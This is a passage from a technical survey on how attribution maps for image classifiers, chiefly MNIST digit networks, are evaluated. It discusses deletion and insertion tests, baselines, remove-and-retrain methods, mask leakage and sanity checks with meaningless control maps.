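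Of the four, comparing two labels is the most natural for digits. Groups would have to be invented, such as "digits with a closed loop". The choice of black as the filling would also need to be reconsidered. Elisha and colleagues found similar trends with other fillings on photographs, but on MNIST a black filling can't test gaps, such as the one at the top of a 4, because they are already black.

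## Does deleting pixels test the map or the model's reaction to strange images?

Blackening pixels can't test the gap at the top of a 4, which is already black, and it may distort the test of other pixels too. Suppose a tester blackens a digit's highest-scoring pixels and the probability of the label falls. The deletion curve looks the same whether those pixels were the evidence for the label or the altered image is so unlike the training images that the network's output no longer means much.

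*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a model's reaction to strange images can lower its accuracy. A network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the evidence, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

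Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, blame the sharp contrasts that replaced pixels create. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, suggest that a network may treat the zeroed pixels as an extra object, which would explain why the probability sometimes jumps up and down along the curve. AttributionLab, the hand-built network with a known answer, provides more direct evidence. When its designers made it respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, deletion and especially insertion became worse at recovering the known ranking of methods.

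Defenders of deletion correctly point out that a classifier's response to a damaged digit is as much a fact about the classifier as its response to a clean one. But an attribution map is supposed to explain the score of one particular image, and the response to a strange image may depend on parts of the network that had little effect on that score. Training also doesn't determine how a digit classifier should label a blank image, so its choice there is more or less accidental.

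Deleting pixels can distort the ranking of methods because some methods' maps produce stranger images than others. Deleting the pixels highlighted by a map of scattered dots leaves a speckled digit, while a smooth map leaves a digit with a clean piece missing. The first method may get a better deletion score just because deleting its pixels makes the image stranger.

### Why black is a special case on MNIST

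On MNIST, testers usually delete a pixel by setting it to black, which is also the background color. The resulting images are much less strange than a photograph with black holes in it, because black in a photograph is a dark object or a shadow. Deleting an empty MNIST pixel changes nothing, and deleting ink leaves black where black could easily have been. Shaving the edge off a stroke leaves a thinner digit that someone might have written, and removing the left side of an 8 leaves roughly a 3.

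MNIST has the advantage that erased ink becomes ordinary background, but whether the resulting image looks natural depends on which pixels the map picks. Erasing every third pixel along a stroke produces a dotted line, which is not how people write digits. The test also avoids strange backgrounds only because it leaves the background alone, so it can't check whether empty pixels affect the label. Pixel-flipping can check this by turning empty pixels into ink, but it adds specks that no pen would make.

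The advantage probably shrinks on notMNIST. Many of its letters have thick, solid strokes, so deleting the highest-scoring pixels of a map with scattered high scores leaves small holes that few fonts have. Some letters are inverted, with a black letter cut out of a white block. Deleting the letter's pixels then changes nothing, because they are already black, while deleting block pixels next to the letter thickens it. A map made with a black baseline has the same problem, since it gives all the credit to the block and none to the letter. A tester could choose the fill colour for each image, for example by copying the border colour, but would have to check that the border is background. Nobody seems to have measured how much these problems affect the results.

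### The baseline decides who gets the credit

The four-pixel example shows how much depends on the reference value. Here are the integrated-gradients scores for s7 on the clean 7, with three different baselines:

| Baseline | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All white (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The score s7 happens to be 0 on all three baseline images, so every row adds up to the same 3 points. With the black baseline, the inked pixels get all 3 points, and d gets none because it is black in both images. With the white baseline, which has full ink everywhere, only d differs between the baseline and the 7. It gets +3 for being blank, because ink there would lower the score by 3 points, and the bar and the stem get nothing.

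None of these maps is wrong. The first explains why the image scores higher than an empty one, and the last explains why it scores higher than a solid white one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article in the online journal Distill, treats each baseline as a different definition of a missing pixel. It also considers drawing baselines from a distribution of images instead of using a single one. In the toy example, averaging the black and white maps gives the mid-grey one, which credits both the ink and the gap.

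A deletion test has to choose a value too. These are the deletion areas for the black-baseline and white-baseline maps, with ties broken alphabetically (low is good):

| Map | Black filling | White filling |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline (order a, b, c, d) | 0.442 | 0.655 |
| White baseline (order d, a, b, c) | 0.558 | 0.196 |

Each map beats the others when deleted pixels are filled with that map's reference value. So a deletion test that fills pixels with black partly tests whether a method also treats black as "missing", as most methods do on MNIST.

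### Storing the same digit with different numbers

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a related problem without deleting any pixels. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST digits, with 0 for an empty pixel and 1 for full ink. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so empty became −1 and full ink became 0. Changing the constants in the network's first layer can cancel this shift exactly. A unit that computed w·x + b now needs the constant b + Σw, and everything after that layer stays the same. The original and adjusted networks both had 98.3% accuracy and gave identical outputs for each digit.

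Since the change made no substantive difference, the maps should have stayed the same too. Plain gradients passed this check, and so did methods that show the input pattern that activates a neuron. But every tested method that divides the output into contributions from the pixels failed in at least some settings.

The toy 7 shows why. Under the new encoding its pixels are (0, 0, 0, −1), and the slopes of s7 are still 1 at c and −3 at d. Gradient times input now gives 3 points to d and none to c, whereas before it gave 1 point to c and none to d. The scores changed because the method compares each pixel with 0, which now means white.

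Shifting the reference with the data solves the problem for integrated gradients, but not for methods with a reference of 0 built into their formula. If a tester wants to compare a digit with black, the baseline must be −1 after the shift, and integrated gradients then gives (1, 1, 1, 0) as before. Tan, who studies how baselines behave under linear changes to the input, proposes a baseline that would move automatically, because the classifier's own uncertainty defines it. Someone still has to decide what "missing" means.

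The same mistake is easy to make in a deletion test. Programs often subtract the average brightness from MNIST images before classifying them. The average is about 33 on a scale from 0 to 255, so setting a "deleted" pixel to 0 after the subtraction makes it dark grey instead of black, and deleting the black background then changes the image.

### Other things to put in the hole

Testers have tried many substitutes for black, and each causes a problem with digits. The mean pixel value is a reasonable neutral colour for photographs, but on MNIST it is a dark grey that hardly any pixel has, and replacing all the stroke pixels of a 3 with it leaves a dark grey 3 on a black background. Blur turns a stroke into a fainter, wider one that a network may still recognize. Random noise adds ink to the background.

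Inpainting replaces deleted pixels with values meant to fit the surrounding image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use a version called noisy linear imputation, which takes little computation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Then it adds a little random noise.

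On a digit, unlike blackening, this puts ink back into isolated deleted pixels. Before noise is added, a pixel in the middle of a thick stroke gets all its ink back, one on the straight edge of a thick stroke gets 2/3, and one in a vertical line a single pixel wide gets 1/3. Deleting the pixels picked out by a scattered map therefore removes very little ink, while deleting a whole stroke removes it completely, because no ink remains nearby to restore it from. That seems fair, since a stroke with a pinhole still has the same shape. But the rule could also fill a deleted gap between two strokes with grey, which would add evidence for another digit.

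A generative network would fill in the deleted pixels more realistically. But a good generator might complete a damaged 7 as a 7 or redraw it as a 1, and the test would then depend on which digit it drew.

Other researchers avoid making holes. Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, a little more at each step, and record how fast accuracy falls. Nieradzik and colleagues use an adversarial attack, which changes all the pixels very slightly in whatever direction hurts the classifier, and apply those changes in the order given by the map. Both tests keep the image close to the original. But they measure the effect of small changes, as gradients do, so it isn't surprising that plain gradients came out best in the first study and SmoothGrad in the second. An adversarial image may also be quite unusual input for the network, even though it looks normal to us,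 because the attack selects it for being one the network handles badly.

The choice of filling can change how the methods rank. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated each test with black, white and two kinds of random filling, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings agreed. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For pixel-flipping, τ was sometimes below 0.2, meaning that two fillings put fewer than 60% of the pairs of methods in the same order. For a version that removes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, τ was always above 0.85.

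Deleting patches may give more stable results because it removes whole features whatever the fill colour, while deleting single pixels mostly adds texture. Stassin and colleagues recommend reporting results for several fillings. There seems to be no such study of MNIST, but RISE ranks very differently in the two published tables of MNIST scores, which may be a sign of the same problem.

### Remove and retrain

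Hooker and colleagues took a more drastic approach. If the altered images are strange to the network, train a network for which they are normal. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
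4. Repeat the training five times and average the results, then do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If a map is good, deleting the pixels it highlights should make accuracy fall quickly, because this removes the evidence the new classifier needs. On three collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than deleting pixels at random. The only maps that did much better than random were VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each gradient before averaging.

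Hooker and colleagues supported their argument for retraining with artificial data. Each example has 16 numbers, of which only the first four contain any signal:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,  label = 1 if z > 0

Here z is the signal, and a is zero except in its first four places. The term d·η is noise that all 16 numbers share, and ε is a little extra noise. They ranked the 12 useless numbers first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, deleting numbers in this order made accuracy fall quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not drop until the 12 useless numbers were gone.

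The example can also support the other side. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, so a sensible linear model uses the 12 "useless" numbers to estimate the noise and subtract it. The original model relies on these numbers, so deleting them wrecks its predictions. They are useless only in the sense that another model could do without them. Retraining therefore tests what any classifier of this kind could use, rather than what this classifier does use.

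Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different model from the one they explained. They reasonably argue that when accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. The result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't fall.

Redundancy can cause this even when the map is correct. In the toy 7, either bar pixel is enough. If a map credits only a, and the tester deletes a from every image, the new classifier will learn to use b and lose no accuracy. The map then scores badly even if the original classifier used only a. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of deletion, since accuracy should drop suddenly once the last redundant copy is gone. But an MNIST stroke has dozens of pixels that carry much the same information, so the drop may come only at high levels of deletion.

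### The shape of the hole gives the answer away

Rong and colleagues found a worse problem. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the tester deletes it and leaves a grey hole in its place. The retrained classifier then gets every picture right by using the position of the hole, so the good map gets a very poor score.

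They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. If C is the label, M is the mask of deleted pixels and x′ is the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The last is the information about the label that you could still get from the mask after seeing the altered image. If the filling makes the mask easy to see, the last term is zero and the left side includes all the information leaked by the mask's shape.

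To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one attribution method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the complete photographs. A second small network could identify almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced by a fixed colour.

Digits probably leak even more. Maps made with a black baseline score only the ink, so deleting the top pixels and filling them with the mean draws the digit again in grey. Black filling hides the mask better because a deleted pixel looks like background. However, even black filling doesn't stop the leak, as the toy example shows. Take a dataset with two kinds of image, the clean 7 (1, 1, 1, 0) and a 1 with only a stem (0, 0, 1, 0). Integrated gradients for s7 ranks a and b first if we break ties alphabetically, and for s1 it ranks c first. Deleting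 the top two pixels leaves these images:

| Image | After deletion | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | "1" | "7" |
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | "1" | "1" |

The original classifier now gets half the images right. The retrained one can get all of them right by learning that a stem means "7" and a blank means "1". That rule makes no sense for real digits, and it works only because the map for each label marked different strokes for deletion.

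Rong and colleagues designed noisy linear imputation to make the mask hard to see. On CIFAR-10, they ranked eight methods by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first, once with retraining and once without. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 when they filled the deleted pixels with a fixed colour and 0.84 when they used noisy linear imputation. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.94. Because retraining barely changed the ranking with noisy linear imputation, they recommend skipping it, and they call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with more than an hour with ROAR.

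ROAD is a sensible default for photographs but needs care on digits, because it adds noise only to the pixels it fills in. In a photograph the noise blends in, but MNIST's background is perfectly flat, so faint specks would mark exactly where the deleted pixels were. Adding the same noise to every pixel would hide the deletions better. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that the filling relies heavily on the properties of image data. A clean digit on an empty background lacks some of the properties of a photograph.

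ROAD's success may also be narrower than it first seemed. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight attribution methods on six kinds of network and four collections of photographs. In this broader setting, ROAD's rankings were no more consistent than those from simple fillings.

Neither ROAR nor ROAD removes the influence of the mask's shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about the network. Retrained networks still reached 61.95% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, but only 5.33% after a randomly placed rectangle of the same size was deleted. The rectangle would get a very good ROAR score, because scattered deletions leave enough of the image to recognise the bird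 and a big rectangle doesn't.

The researchers then blurred existing attribution maps, which makes the deleted regions more like blocks. Blurring can't add information about the network because it uses only the map, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. So a blurry map scores better with retraining because it deletes larger regions, while a speckled map may score better without retraining because deleting its pixels makes the images stranger.

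### What the 2026 study found

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that negative scores are much of the reason respectable methods lose to random deletion. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels that count against the label survive longest, and these are often very informative. For example, a stroke that a 7 shares with a 1 may count against "7" in the map of a 7 and strongly for "1" in the map of a 1. ROAR then deletes the stroke from the 1s but leaves it in the 7s, so it becomes a reliable sign of a 7. Cai and colleagues prove that such shared features become more informative after deletion. The toy dataset above shows the same reversal, although its stem has a positive score for both labels.

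A pixel can even raise the score for a label and still lower its probability. If ξ is the amount the pixel adds to a score before the softmax, this happens for label y when

1 < exp(ξ for y) < average of exp(ξ for each other label)

The average weights each of the other labels by its probability when the pixel is absent. In the toy classifier, the stem adds 1 point to both s1 and s7, so the probability of "7" doesn't change. If the stem added 2 points to s1 instead, it would lower the probability of "7" even though it would still raise s7. Negative scores on the digit itself therefore don't mean that the map is bad.

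Cai and colleagues propose to turn the test around and keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of deleting them. They also propose a cheaper version that leaves most of the original network alone and adjusts only its last layer, on 10% of the training images. This keeps the test closer to the network that the map explains. A companion test deletes pixels by the size of their score, whatever the sign. These are the accuracies on MNIST with 90% of the pixels gone, for a convolutional network that gets 99.04% of the complete digits right:

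| Test | Good result | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete highest, retrain fully (ROAR) | Low | 78.62 | 88.93 | 89.30 | 97.02 |
| Keep highest, retrain fully | High | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| Keep highest, adjust all layers briefly | High | 55.95 | 87.55 | 94.77 | 98.95 |
| Keep highest, adjust last layer | High | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
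| Delete largest of either sign, adjust last layer | Low | 32.87 | 22.07 | 23.05 | 11.35 |

Integrated gradients ranks last in the first row and first in all the others. This is the clearest evidence on MNIST that the design of a retraining test can reverse its result.

These results are weaker evidence that integrated gradients is the best method. Only about 150 of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST digit contain any ink. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every empty pixel a score of exactly zero. Keeping its top 78 pixels therefore keeps up to 78 pixels of ink, while keeping 78 random pixels keeps about 15. Deleting the 706 pixels with the largest scores of either sign removes all the ink and leaves a blank image. The 11.35% in the last row fits this, because a network that answers "1" every time scores exactly that on the MNIST test set. Any map that gave the background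 zero and the ink nonzero scores would do just as well in that row, even if it came from a network with random weights.

The same arithmetic may explain the bad ROAR result. If about half of a digit's ink has negative scores, deleting the highest-scoring pixels first removes the positive ink, then the whole background, and leaves a legible half of the digit. Ranking pixels by brightness would be a useful control in all these tests, but the study compares its three methods only with random deletion.

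The argument is also partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to win because it has a stronger theory behind it, and they count its win as support for their tests. They also insist that the filling should match the method's baseline, because the baseline gives the scores their meaning. The toy table of deletion areas supports this, but it also shows that matching the two gives a method an advantage. Keeping pixels can leak the label just as deleting them can, because the map determines which pixels are kept and a retrained network can learn to infer the label from that selection. Adjusting only the last layer reduces this leak but doesn't eliminate it.

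Their tests can still give the favoured method, integrated gradients, a poor result, which is a good sign. On Swin-T, a transformer network for photographs, it did hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be nearly flat along much of the path from the baseline, or that contributions may cancel. With the score (x₁ − x₂)², for example, raising both inputs together from 0 to 1 gives each an attribution of zero, although changing either one alone would change the score.

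### An experiment that would separate the two readings

Retraining on images with deleted pixels stops them from being strange to the model, but it also changes the model being tested. Filling the deleted pixels with better replacement values makes the images less strange by an unknown amount. Measuring the strangeness would be more useful, and experiments on MNIST take little enough compute to do this properly.

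The first step is to build images with known evidence, as in the stricter version of Decoy-MNIST. Each digit gets a random label from 0 to 9 and a small white square in one of ten places along the border, one for each label, so that only the square indicates the label. One classifier trains on these images as they are. A second trains on the same images with random pixels blackened, scattered or in blocks, in amounts from none to nearly all. These masks don't depend on the label, so they can't reveal it, and damaged images are normal inputs for the second classifier. GOAR describes a related idea, in which a stand-in model trains on images with pixels masked at random with 50% probability. Here the maps would explain the second classifier itself, so the test wouldn't need to switch models partway through.

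The next step is to blacken the square in one copy of each new test image and, in a separate copy, the same number of inked pixels in the digit. Blackening the square should bring the probability of the label down to around one in ten for both classifiers. Blackening part of the digit removes no evidence about the label, so any fall in the probability is a reaction to the damage. If the critics are right about MNIST, the probability will fall clearly for the first classifier and hardly at all for the second, whereas if the defenders are right, it will hardly fall for either. Repeating the test with dotted and solid deletions would also show whether speckled maps get an unfair advantage.

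The last step is to train both kinds of classifier on ordinary digits with their true labels, compute maps for each, and rank the attribution methods by deletion without retraining. If damage to the digit made little difference in the first part and the two rankings agree, black-filled deletion on MNIST mostly tests the maps. If the damage mattered and the rankings differ, many published scores partly measure how networks react to broken digits. Running the same experiment on notMNIST, with holes in bold letters and a separate count for inverted letters, would show whether MNIST's black background has made the problem harder to see. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on either dataset.

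## Do the tests agree, and would a meaningless map pass them?

A good map can score badly because the digit is damaged. The choice of test can also give it a bad score, even when the classifier and the images stay the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, encountered this on MNIST with their own method, FullGrad. In most networks, gradient times input accounts for only part of a label's score. The rest comes from constants that the network adds at its neurons. In the toy classifier, s1 = 1 + c, so 1 of the clean 7's 2 points for "1" comes from a constant, and gradient times input leaves it out. FullGrad maps the constants' contributions at every convolutional layer, enlarges each map to image size, and adds them all to the gradient-times-input map. On MNIST, Srinivas and Fleuret tried one version that drops the signs before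 adding and one that keeps them.

Their first test was the conversion of an 8 into a 3, which Shrikumar and colleagues had designed for DeepLIFT:

| Map | Shift in log-odds from "8" to "3" (high is good) |
|---|---|
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 ± 18.20 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 |
| FullGrad, signs dropped | 8.26 ± 21.44 |
| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 |

The second test blackened the pixels with the lowest scores and measured how far the network's output moved, as a fraction of its original value. A good map should find pixels that don't matter, so a small change is good:

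| Map | 50% of pixels removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, signs dropped | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Random | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

Integrated gradients moved from third place to first, and the signed version of FullGrad from first to third.

The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations across images. If the conversion test used about a thousand 8s, as the original test did, each average would be uncertain by roughly 0.6 points. FullGrad's lead of 1 point over the plain gradient may therefore be due to chance, but the gap of almost 5 points between the two versions of FullGrad is unlikely to be.

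That gap is also the most informative result, because the two versions differ only in their signs. Turning an 8 into a 3 depends on distinguishing strokes that count for "8" from strokes that count against it. The size of each score is enough to find pixels that don't matter, and a signed ranking fails at this because it removes strongly negative pixels first.

The perfect zero for integrated gradients is less informative than it seems, because the method's black baseline gives every empty pixel a score of zero, and a typical digit has about 634 of them. When the test blackened half of the image, or 392 pixels, those pixels were already black. At 70%, or 549 pixels, this was still true of most digits. The test started to remove much ink only at 90%. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that using black-and-white digits and replacing pixels with black may suit integrated gradients.

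### Consistency from image to image

A single reversal could be a quirk of two tests. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked the tests more systematically with statistics that psychologists use for questionnaires and exams. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and asked how well the judges agree. The measure is Krippendorff's α:

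α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

They used a convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all 10,000 test images. The four methods were the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, and an edge detector served as a control. Two of the tests removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, either highest-scoring first or lowest-scoring first. The third blanked one pixel at a time and correlated the drop in output with the pixel's score. These are the values of α for the four real methods, with 100 pixels removed in the first two tests:

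| Test | Mean colour as filling | Random colours as filling |
|---|---|---|
| Remove highest-scoring pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Remove lowest-scoring pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Blank one pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an α below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, even with the edge detector included, which was easy to rank because it usually did badly when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first.

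A low α means that knowing which method is better on average helps little in deciding which map to trust for a particular image. The average ranking can still be right, and with 10,000 images, the averages for the two removal tests were very precise.

A different problem with the average rankings was that the two removal orders contradicted each other. When the mean colour replaced the removed pixels, gradient times input ranked best if the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and worst if the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. In the second case, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest, although the edge detector never uses the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that both methods give low scores to large areas of even colour, and that painting over those areas removes little information. Signed methods do badly in this order, as the signed version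 of FullGrad did on MNIST, because their negative pixels are removed first.

Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset and present their results as a warning about what can happen. A broader study by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, scored 14 methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in the same format) and six collections of colour images.

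Small, clean images make a test more repeatable. Most tests gave their most consistent rankings on the two greyscale datasets, where most methods also beat a random map on nearly every test. But correlations between different tests were still mostly low, and the pattern was similar for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Different properties, or nothing stable?

Correlations between tests may be low because the tests measure different properties of a map, in which case a method can legitimately do well on one and badly on another, or because some of the tests measure mostly noise. One can distinguish these explanations by changing a detail of a test and checking whether its results stay consistent.

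By that standard, blanking one pixel at a time on CIFAR-10 looks close to noise. When the mean colour replaced the pixel, α was 0.04, and every method's average score was near zero. This is plausible, because a single pixel of a photograph rarely affects the label.

Deletion scores seem to agree better when the filling changes. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores that used a constant colour, blur or random values as the filling. For insertion, the range was 0.54 to 0.89. Stassin and colleagues found much weaker agreement between fillings, but they compared the order of the methods. Gevaert and colleagues instead correlated each method's scores across images, then averaged over methods. Some of the agreement they found may come from the images, because their deletion score is the network's average output, and an image with a high output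 to begin with will tend to score high under every filling, whatever the map looks like.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the tests to disagree. Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish local importance, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a pixel, from global importance, which is how much of the output a pixel accounts for. They prove that, in general, no map with one score per pixel can fully capture both. For example, a score might equal x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are larger. At (1.5, 1.5), the gradient is (3, 1), so x₁ matters more, but integrated gradients from a black baseline gives (2.5, 3.5), so x₂ matters more. At (4, 4), the gradient is the same, but integrated gradients gives (10, 6). Neither method is wrong, but a test based on small nudges will rate the gradient map higher, and a test based on adding up contributions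 will rate the integrated gradients map higher.

A method can do well on one test and very badly on another. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) compared eight methods on ImageNet. SmoothGrad came third in the pointing game, with its highest-scoring pixel on the object 89% of the time. It came last on ROAD, the deletion test with smooth fillings, and last on both measures that multiply the image by the map and check the classifier's confidence. The pointing game depends only on the highest-scoring pixel, while multiplying by a map with only a few bright specks darkens nearly the whole photograph.

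On MNIST, the FullGrad results favour the first explanation, because the same change in the map had opposite effects on the two tests, for a clear reason. This is only one case, and nobody seems to have published a table of α values for MNIST as detailed as the one for CIFAR-10.

### Scrambling the network

A map unrelated to the network shouldn't do well on any test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into two checks. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network can't do better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

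The researchers ran both checks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only the first on ImageNet. For MNIST, they used a convolutional network (99.2% accuracy) and a fully connected one (98.7%). The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the first check because their maps barely changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. Their maps still looked like the original image after the network had lost what it had learned. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the researchers ignored signs, but if they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost immediately on the ImageNet network. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods multiply by the image, or do something close to it, so the image shows through regardless of the gradient. They found the effect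 especially strong on MNIST because the background is zero.

When signs are ignored, two maps can have a rank correlation near 1 even if they share only the outline of the digit. For example, when two maps of the same digit have zeros on the 634 empty pixels and unrelated random values on the 150 inked ones, their rank correlation is about 0.985. With the signs included, it averages zero.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the problem may lie in the task rather than the method. An MNIST image contains only the digit, which is also what a correct map should highlight. An untrained network may respond to the digit too, because nothing else is there. The maps for the trained and untrained networks would then look alike even if the method were accurate for both.

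To test this, they changed the task by deleting the bottom half of 50% of the digits and training a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. They also added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify which shape was added, if any, and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. The maps from both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted whichever object the network had to recognise.

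The objection is a good one, and it shows that guided backpropagation does depend on the network to some extent. But the evidence is example pictures without measurements, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Someone who looks at the method's map of an ordinary digit, such as a 3, also still can't tell whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check is weaker than it seemed, because on a suitable task both methods pass and the check gives no reason to prefer one.

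### The digit as its own map

Scrambling the network exposes methods that ignore it. A more direct approach is to score a meaningless map alongside the attribution methods. Random pixel scores are the usual baseline, but they are a weak one on MNIST because they spread removals over a mostly empty image. An edge detector is a stronger baseline, and so is a blob in the middle of the image, since every digit is centred.

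The meaningless map that is hardest for the tests to reject is probably the digit itself, with each pixel's brightness as its score. On the toy 7 this map is (1, 1, 1, 0), the same as integrated gradients and Shapley values give for s7. With ties broken alphabetically, it gets the best possible deletion area, 0.442, without using the classifier.

There seems to be no published deletion score for the raw digit on MNIST, but some arithmetic gives a limit. Suppose deleted pixels turn black and the classifier is nearly certain at the start. Ranking by brightness removes all the ink within the first 150 pixels, or 19% of the image. Even if the probability stayed at 1 until the last inked pixel disappeared, the image would be black for the other 81% of the curve. A classifier's probabilities for a black image add up to 1 over the ten digits, so the average over a balanced set of test images is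 0.1. The deletion area is therefore at most about

0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.27

In the published scores with black filling, LIME had a deletion area of 0.388 on MNIST, which is worse than the raw digit would score. LRP, DeepLIFT and RISE scored 0.120, well below the raw digit's limit, but that limit is a worst case and the raw digit would probably score lower. Insertion from a black image favors the raw digit just as much. The digit is complete once the first 19% of the pixels are restored, so its insertion area is at least about 0.80.

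LRP and DeepLIFT may be better than a copy of the image, but a deletion score with black filling can't show this unless the researchers also report the copy's score.

Other tests easily detect that the raw digit is a meaningless map. It stays the same when the classifier's weights change. It is also the same for every label, so subtracting the map for "3" from the map for "8" leaves nothing, and the conversion test erases no pixels. The raw digit assigns no importance to empty space, whereas the DFAX maps in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* highlight the hollow centre of a 0, the space beside a 1 and the area left of a 3. If a classifier uses those areas, a test that adds ink to them should favour DFAX's map.

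### Meaningless maps in recent comparisons

Two studies from 2026 show how much simple controls can change the conclusions. Both use photographs.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a classifier that separates real product photographs from ones that an AI system has generated. They compared 15 attribution methods with random scores, a centred blob and an edge map, and counted a method as successful in the deletion test only if its lead over the best of these had a 95% interval entirely above zero. The best control for deletion was the random map. Twelve methods passed on real photographs with an AI-edited region, and eight passed on fully generated ones. Some of the results:

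| Map | Lead over random in deletion, edited photos | Lead over random in deletion, generated photos | Pointing game, edited photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.605 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.205 |
| Centred blob | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.560 |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.650 |
| Random | – | – | 0.075 |

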